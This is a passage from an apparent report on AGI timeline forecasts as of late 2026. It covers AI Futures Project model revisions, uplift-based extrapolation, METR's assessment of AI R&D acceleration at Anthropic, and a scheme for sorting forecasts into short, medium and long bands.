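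With Lifland's December settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last in the median case if only research taste improved. But doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in the model behind *AI 2027*. Outcomes ranged from superintelligence within months of SAR to an intelligence explosion that stalled until the company had more chips.

The designers say that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster chooses a range for every input, runs the model many times and then uses judgement to adjust the result. In December, Lifland moved the model's median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and developers might run short of training data.

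### December 2025 to August 2026

The forecasters' median dates for AC moved earlier in each of the next two updates.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The December dates were late mainly because the group had rebuilt its model. In single runs on Lifland's median inputs, the *AI 2027* model predicted the superhuman coder for January 2027 and the new one predicted December 2031. Very little of the roughly five-year difference came from new information about AI. About two of the years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. The group had wrongly assumed in the old model that software research doesn't get harder as it advances, and a bug had exaggerated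 the help from early AI. The group added about a year each by counting the chips that experiments need, expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and revising other inputs.

The model's forecast conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that AC was less than five years away, but Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model. Kokotajlo also expected the benchmark trends to slow within a year or two, because companies had been rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, and seemed unlikely to keep increasing it as quickly.

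By April the slowdown hadn't come. METR's revised tasks and the results of three new models showed the horizon growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the horizon required for AC from three years to one. As commercial evidence, the AI Futures Project noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

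Both forecasters did more than extend the time horizon at a constant doubling rate. If the required horizon is one year and the horizon doubles every four months, counting from Mythos gives mid-2029, a year later than Kokotajlo's April median. Most of the difference presumably comes from superexponential growth and from AI speeding up research, the two parts of the model with the least data behind them.

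### Extrapolating uplift

In August the group began relying less on the horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating when AC will arrive. One extrapolates the growth in AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They find it easier to say how much uplift would amount to full automation than what horizon would.

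The simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x, and a doubling time of five months. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1x means no help. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028 when counted from August 2026.

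All three inputs are disputed, and other values from the same post give quite different dates.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |

The 4x figure comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Their estimates had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower. The 32x figure is the full model's median for AC, and the 1.2x figure is the top of the range that METR measured in a recent study of developers.

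Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, six months earlier than the date from the simple calculation. In the full model, uplift grows faster as AC approaches, and AI speeds up its own improvement. The horizon, uplift and revenue methods also gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group admitted that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

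The forecasters still disagreed widely about how late AC might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of AC by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Halstead also thought the model was too confident, and lowered its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up work come from asking people, who aren't very good at judging it. In a 2025 trial, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that a temporary slowdown was believable for the models of early 2025 but much harder to believe for later ones. The participant had also kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, so the trial may have missed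 the work where AI helped most.

METR's follow-up study measured an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR believes this is too low because people who expect AI to help them are less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

Survey results also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. METR (2026) reported in May that respondents to its own survey said AI had made their work about three times faster but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. AI may help someone write ten quick analyses that weren't worth doing before, which increases speed much more than value. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. That growth is far slower than what Anthropic's staff reported.

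In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Counting code avoids relying on opinion, but it can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) used such figures to estimate researchers' uplift and got more than 2x under several assumptions. It cautioned that this could be too high because AI may write longer code for the same job, or people may be producing code of little value, some of it because working with AI is fun.

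The controlled studies' figures are probably too low, and the surveys' are too high. Kokotajlo's 2x is a sensible figure between them, but nobody has measured it.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Forecasters can avoid the question of uplift by checking directly whether AI is improving faster. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the finding didn't show that AI was doing the research. That spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

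In November METR published much stronger evidence, after its staff had spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and answers that can be marked. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

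The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The rate of improvement therefore rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This factor depends on how one estimates the difficulty of the test questions, and METR's alternative assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

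Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR saw two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 understates the change.

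Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend, but outsiders can't test them. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, even METR didn't have unrestricted access to them.

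METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no shortage of data or computing power holding progress back. AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might soon change.

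Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for ruling out computation. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is still a guess, but METR's judgement deserves weight because its team had access that no other outsider has had and took no payment from Anthropic.

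Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

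### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, but took no part in the investigation.

Effective compute grows through additional chips and better algorithms, and AI researchers can speed up only algorithmic progress. If each normally contributes half of the growth and the supply of chips doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

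Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics in which labour and experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to

√(labour × computation for experiments).

With the same computation, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The labour needed then keeps rising, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be perhaps 10x. This is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which would help far more than having ten times as many staff.

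Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12x from internal models, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. The match gives some support to both figures, but less than it appears to, because the true requirement could, as Cotra admits, be substantially higher or lower, and staff surveys tend to overstate uplift. Conversely, anyone who thinks Anthropic's researchers are only three times as productive has a reason to doubt that AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress.

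### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, a rough calculation also gives about 1.7.

Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the fastest, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. That version also put the chance of SAR arriving before 2029 at 50%. Now all of the forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. The change was especially large for Lifland, whose August median for AC, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

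The group supported the new date with several calculations.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
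| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but they are not independent. Several are based on Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it, and those would all be later if Anthropic's recent progress turned out to be exaggerated. Davidson's date also assumes that AI progress can keep accelerating through better software alone. But most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates for SAR earlier.

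For the February date, the group ran its August model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. The median of those runs was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the date moved later.

The filtered result relies on the fewer than 4% of the model's runs that match what seems to have happened. A model that gave these events such a low probability may be badly wrong, and keeping only the matching runs doesn't necessarily fix it. The group looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no strong conclusion. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of an average human researcher by September 2026. Early results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August, give this a little independent support. In those results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research choices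 with checkable answers.

METR's estimate may also be too high. At the bottom of its range, progress would be 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that extra speed, its contribution would be only about 1.24x, roughly what other forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Someone who trusted the August model would give more weight to the lower part of METR's range, but filtering for exactly 1.7x excludes those lower values.

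### Reasons to expect a later date

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%. If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues call SAR in 2027 likely, but their disagreement with Mowshowitz is small. Mowshowitz points out that past measurements are noisy and that a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the forecast date substantially.

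Mowshowitz also thinks METR's report should have surprised people less. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months, and six weeks earlier the published assessment of Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. This criticism applies to forecasters who had dismissed the companies' statements as marketing, but they had some reason to wait for an outside check.

METR's finding may also not apply to all of AI research. Chan and Huamani report that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress may not have sped up as much on messier work, where success is hard to define, and a SAR would have to do both kinds of work.

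Redwood Research estimates that horizons at 50% reliability are two or three times shorter on AI companies' internal tasks, which is another reason for caution. If the same is true at 80% reliability, Mythos's 3.1-hour horizon in May would be roughly one to one and a half hours on those tasks.

The work that AI does badly could also limit how much it speeds up research overall. If AI did three-quarters of a researcher's work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the researcher would be only four times as fast. Cotra's 10x speedup would require that no more than a tenth of the work stay at the old speed.

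## How forecasts are sorted into short, medium and long

Short, medium and long timelines have no standard definitions. Some writers set their own limits, and many use the words without giving any. To sort a forecast, someone has to choose a milestone, a single date from the forecaster's probability distribution, a year to start counting from, and the number of years that still counts as "short". Two careful people can choose differently and put the same forecast in different groups.

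### Four choices

The choice of milestone can change which group a forecast falls into. In October 2025, the median forecast among Metaculus users was less than two years away for "weakly general" AI and eight years away for the site's main AGI question. If "short" means within five years, only the first forecast counts as short.

Which date is taken from the distribution matters just as much. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, but Kokotajlo left a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050 or never. This forecast counts as short if it is sorted by the mode or median, but very long if sorted by the date by which TED-AI has a 90% chance of arriving.

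Some reviewers use an earlier point than the median. 80,000 Hours, for example, compares groups of forecasters by the year in which their estimated chance that superhuman machine intelligence will have arrived reaches 25%. For the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, that year was about 2032, nine years after the survey, while their 50% date was 24 years after it.

Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a 2024 review of published forecasts, uses an even lower threshold. It counts people as taking short timelines seriously if they give transformative AI more than about a 5% or 10% chance of arriving within 15 years. One of its "short timeline anticipators" is Holden Karnofsky, who in 2021 gave a chance of just over 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2060. The threshold suits the review's purpose, because a 10% chance of something so disruptive may be reason enough to prepare for it. But a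 reader who knew only that Karnofsky had short timelines would not expect a median 39 years away.

The review's other group, the sceptics, often declined to give dates of their own, so any list of forecasts sorted into date bands leaves out some of the strongest doubters.

The remaining choices are when to start counting and where to set the cutoffs between categories. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, and he reaffirmed that date in March 2024. Almost anyone would call the first forecast long, because the date was thirty years away, and the second short, because it was five years away.

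### Published limits, and how "long" became shorter

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) describes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* how the meanings of "short" and "long" have changed. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, so preparations should begin. People with "long" timelines saw no sign of it arriving in the next 30 years or so. As late as 2016, one writer used 8,500 words to justify giving it a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By 2025, some company leaders expected it within about three years, and many people known for long timelines were saying 10 or 20 years.

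A forecast of 15 years would therefore have counted as short in 2016 and as long in 2025. Anyone who reads an old argument about "short timelines" needs to know its date.

The change in meaning may be confined to people who follow AI closely. One reader of Toner's essay objected that when a room of computational physicists was asked in 2025 whether AI might soon replace them, they laughed and said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. Many specialists also still give dates beyond the new "long". For example, the LEAP experts' median forecast was 2050, which was 24 years away, even assuming that AGI comes this century.

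Convergence Analysis lowered its limit for "short" timelines within about a year. Its 2024 review loosely defined "short" as up to around 15 years and "very short" as five years or less. *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, which it published in 2025, defines "short" as within ten years, or by 2035. The latest date that counts as short therefore moved from about 2039 to 2035.

Forethought's essay doesn't set limits for short, medium and long timelines, but its examples suggest some. It describes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as having very short timelines. In early 2025, Amodei said that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. The essay's example of a long timeline is Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for automating all remote work, which was then 20 years away.

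| Source | "Short" | "Long" |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, on usage before ChatGPT | Within 10 to 20 years | More than 30 years, if ever |
| Convergence Analysis, 2024 | Up to about 15 years ("very short" is up to 5) | – |
| Convergence Analysis, 2025 | Up to 10 years | – |
| Toner, on usage in 2025 | Within about 5 years | 10 to 20 years |
| Forethought, 2026 | Within about 5 years ("very short") | 20 years |

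The five-year figures for Toner and Forethought are rough estimates based on their examples. Sources rarely set a limit for "medium". Forethought mentions it once, in brackets, as a position people might argue for between short and long.

### A working rule

The rule used here sorts each forecast by its median, counted from the date the forecaster made it:

- short: up to 5 years
- medium: more than 5 years and up to 15
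- long: more than 15 years

This report uses the same boundaries as Convergence Analysis' 2024 review, 5 and 15 years, but names the categories differently. What the review called "very short" is short here, and the rest of its "short" is medium. These names are closer to how people spoke in 2025 and 2026, though the 10 to 20 years that Toner describes as the new "long" falls on both sides of the 15-year boundary.

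The median is the most practical date to use because surveys, panels and modellers usually publish one.

Counting from the date of the forecast keeps each forecast in its original group. Cotra's 2020 median for transformative AI was 2050, thirty years away. If we counted from the present instead, that forecast would become medium in 2035 and short in 2045, even though Cotra abandoned it in 2022. The drawback is that forecasters who keep repeating the same date, as Kurzweil did, move into a shorter group without changing their minds, so one has to compare the dates themselves to see whether someone's view has changed.

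The rule is to count the months from the forecast to the predicted arrival when the forecaster gives months, and to subtract the year of the forecast from the predicted year when only a year is available. The three forecasts below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Superhuman AI Researcher | AGI | High-level machine intelligence |
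| Made in | December 2026 | June 2026 | March 2020 |
| 10% date | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Most likely year | 2028 | 2029 | 2033 |
| Median | 2029 | 2031 | 2040 |
| Years to median | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Band | Short | Short, on the boundary | Long |

Forecast A is clearly short, but only as a forecast of when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. The same person might expect AI able to do every desk job to take another ten years, which would be a medium forecast.

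Forecast B is short because its median is exactly five years away. If the forecaster were asked for a month and said October 2031, the median would be five years and four months after the forecast. That would make the forecast medium, even though the forecaster's beliefs hadn't changed. It would also become medium if the forecaster had been assuming that nobody slows AI down, and then allowed for a slowdown that moved the median to 2032. When a forecast is this close to a boundary between bands, readers learn much more from the predicted date than from the band.

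Forecast C is long and will stay long. If its author repeated the date of 2040 in December 2026, the new forecast would be medium, at 14 years. Even in 2020, Forecast C could have counted as short, medium or long, depending on which part of it someone used to sort it. Its most likely year was 13 years away, so someone using the mode would have called it medium. It also gave a 10% chance within ten years, so its author roughly qualifies as taking short timelines seriously by the test in Convergence Analysis' 2024 review.

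### Sorting by method and by outlook

Many reviewers group forecasts by method. Convergence Analysis separates forecasts that come directly from a quantitative model from those that rely on someone's judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, has four main categories: expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends.

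RAND adds investment as an indirect signal. The largest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which suggests that they expect a great deal from it, but the spending doesn't show when they expect it. RAND also points out that the biggest investors often make the boldest forecasts, so the investment and the forecasts aren't independent, and that some companies may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind.

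Sorting by method helps a reader spot errors that several forecasts share. Survey results all depend on wording, for example, and models based on computing power all depend on a guess at how much of it AGI requires. Knowing the method is much less help in predicting a forecast's date, since Cotra's model and Crox's rerun of a similar one gave dates twenty years apart. RAND suggests that prediction platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys because they need a milestone that someone can check, which tends to be narrower and easier to reach. This is plausible, but Metaculus' main AGI question also requires a robot, which makes its milestone harder to reach.

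The review also sorts people by how they think AI will develop. "Scaling maximalists" expect today's methods, more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think developers need new ideas as well. Some expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and others in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" expect AI to transform the economy in the 2040s or later.

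The economic skeptics are forecasting a different event from the other groups, so these groups are not simply short, medium and long timelines. RAND notes that the skeptics may hold any view about when AGI will exist, because they doubt that businesses and governments will put it to use quickly. Someone could expect AGI in 2029 and an economic transformation in 2045. Putting that person in a "long" group would hide the first forecast, and averaging the two dates would make no sense.

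RAND's description of scaling maximalists has also dated quickly. RAND describes them as treating better algorithms as incidental compared with more computing power, and gives *AI 2027* as its most detailed example. But people who, as of November 2026, expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 relied heavily on AI finding better algorithms.

The outlook doesn't determine the band either. RAND's leading example of a paradigm shift advocate is Yann LeCun, who argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and can't plan. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. The quoted range is a medium timeline, and before ChatGPT people would have called it short.

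LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe how far AI has come by the end of 2030, not when it will reach any particular milestone.

### Sorting by forecaster

Sorting forecasts by who made them makes it easier to ask what each group knows and what might bias its forecasts. 80,000 Hours does this with five groups, using the date by which each group thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI will have arrived.

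| Group | Forecast made | 25% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | 1 |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 2027 | 2 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 | 6 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | 9 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | 25 |

Company leaders, for example, have seen unreleased systems but benefit from investors' excitement. The table can't show how much of the difference between groups comes from the type of forecaster, because the groups weren't all asked about the same milestone and the latest arrival dates come from the oldest forecasts, made before ChatGPT.

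Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tried to sort the whole history of AI forecasts. They divided predictions into four types:

- timelines, which say when something will happen
- scenarios, which say what will follow if certain conditions hold
- plans, which say that a particular approach would succeed if someone tried it
- claims about the field as a whole, including arguments that AI is impossible

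The difference between a timeline and a scenario still causes trouble. *AI 2027* was mainly a scenario, and newspapers reported it as a timeline.

They also listed six grounds for a prediction: a causal model, a trend with no causal explanation, comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, expert authority, and non-expert authority. Forecasters often combine several. Kurzweil, for instance, compared computing with biological evolution, built a causal model from that comparison, and used the historical trend in computer chips as input to the model.

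Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI, collected 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single date for human-level AI. If the predictor gave a range, Armstrong used the middle, and if the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. If someone had forecast only a weaker AI or a superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged. Armstrong also had to judge whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. Armstrong thus had to make most of the choices that sorting forecasts requires today, and the resulting dates are only roughly comparable.

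### Always about twenty years away?

Of the 95 timeline predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cynical explanation that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant, but is too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during that stage of their career. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

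Their most quoted result was that experts and non-experts made the same predictions. In their count, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) fell in the 16-to-25-year range. They also reported a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, though 15 is too few to prove much.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column marking predictions that rested on "expert authority", which describes the grounds for a prediction and not the person who made it, so an AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could count as a non-expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged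 the error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's actual field, using a wider range of 10 to 25 years. For comparison, the last column below shows the share that would fall in that range if each group's predictions for the next 75 years were spread evenly.

| Predictors | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away | 10–25 years, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 18% |
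| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 16% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 10% |
| All | 36% | 22% | 16% |

Forecasts varied with who made them. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, and half of the people outside all three fields expected to wait more than 75 years. Armstrong saw a preference for the 10-to-25-year range in every group except those outsiders, but warned that the data were extremely sparse. The overall share in this range is 36%, the same as in the original paper, but the range is about 50% wider, so the preference looks weaker. Some clustering is natural, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date.

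Many forecasts cluster near the 15-year boundary, so similar forecasts can fall in different bands. Someone who says 14 years is grouped separately from someone who says 17, though neither could defend the three-year difference. A boundary at 20 years would probably be worse, because so many people give "about twenty years" as a round number. A boundary at 15 at least separates those who say ten from those who say twenty.

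Forecasts of advanced machine intelligence have moved much closer to the present. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, and the wait for AGI on Metaculus has fallen even further. Convergence Analysis reports that a 2023 public survey of 1,099 Americans gave a median of two years for AGI. These results don't fit the "moving horizon" bias cited by RAND, in which forecasters place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks them, though that pattern may have been real up to 2012. For Metaculus forecasts, the cutoff that now matters is five years.

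## Who expects what in late 2026, and who has moved

In late 2026, most forecasters who give a date expect superhuman machine intelligence in less than five years or more than twenty, and few are left in between. Those who expect it within five years mostly think AI will soon take over AI research. The forecasts of more than twenty years are largely survey and panel averages, and all of those averages are from before November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

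The short band has also gained some well-known members, including Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would probably have said it was at least "the better part of a decade" away.

The table lists forecasters' dates in order of their stated medians or, where they haven't stated a median, the closest figure they have given. An asterisk marks a date given without a probability.

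| Forecaster | Milestone | Median or nearest stated date | Date of statement | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project forecasters | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), if nobody slows development | 2027 | November 2026 | Short |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR, if nobody slows development | Probably 2028 | November 2026 | Short |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030* | November 2026 | Short |
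| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029* | October 2026 | Short |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a company goal)* | October 2025 | Short |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | 2027 to early 2028* | January 2025 | Short |
| Metaculus users | AGI, including a robot test | April 2030 | December 2026 | Short |
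| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | Full automation | 2040 | November 2026 | Medium |
| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade"* | 2024 | Medium |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | Spring 2026 | Long |
| LEAP experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | Spring 2026 | Long |
| AI Impacts respondents | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 2047 | October 2023 | Long |
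| AI Impacts respondents | Full automation of labour (FAOL) | 2116 | October 2023 | Long |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows development | No median; one chance in three within a year | November 2026 | None |

Mowshowitz's date is an inference from his odds, which are slightly below 50% for 2027 but apparently above it by the end of 2028.

The milestones in the short band differ widely. Patel's "superintelligence" is AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field, which the AI Futures Project would call top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Altman's milestone is closer to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and someone could expect it in 2028 but Patel's much later.

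### What the company heads have said

Hassabis has repeatedly moved his forecast earlier. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years. Allowing for the four months between the last two statements, the near end of his range moved about eight months earlier, from mid-2029 to late 2028, and the far end about twenty months, from mid-2031 to late 2029. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, cautions that other outlets give longer windows for early 2026, so the full sequence is disputed.

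Hassabis also sets a high bar, defining AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a test that a system could fail even if it did most desk jobs well: train it only on knowledge from before 1912 and see whether it can work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915.

澎湃新闻 reports that one of his reasons for the earlier date is the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. In February the company reported a system more than twice as accurate as its predecessor, AlphaFold 3, at predicting how a molecule binds to a protein in the hardest cases. The result is impressive but weak evidence about AGI, because a specialised system can be superb at one task and useless at others.

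Amodei's dates in the table come from remarks in Davos in January 2025. According to Kanchwala, he expected AI to outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years. The earlier date, January 2027, is now a month away. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI was aiming for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and might fail completely. This was a goal rather than a forecast, and a company can set a goal it has only a modest chance of meeting, so Altman's own median could be later.

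All three men have reasons to name early dates, because their companies need to raise money and hire researchers. Someone who thought AGI was forty years away would also be unlikely to run such a company. But an early date can be inconvenient too, because it gives governments a reason to regulate. Hassabis told the Journal that governments should not write rules before the technology is better understood, which is an awkward position for someone who expects AGI in two or three years.

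They have also seen models that nobody outside the companies has, so 80,000 Hours advises against ignoring their forecasts. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, but maybe only by a few years. The AI Futures Project made a similar argument in April about company researchers it respects, some of whom expected automated AI research even sooner than it did. It gave their opinion little weight. But it would have seen good reason to doubt that automated coding was possible by 2029 if nobody inside the companies had thought so, which means that the belief of some insiders must be at least some evidence that it is possible.

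METR's investigation supports what Anthropic had said about the speed of its research. It gives much less support to Amodei's date, which also depends on what happens after AI research speeds up.

### The argument from automated research

The people who moved into the short band in November mostly did so because AI seems to be taking over AI research. Patel cites figures from two companies. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most raised their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

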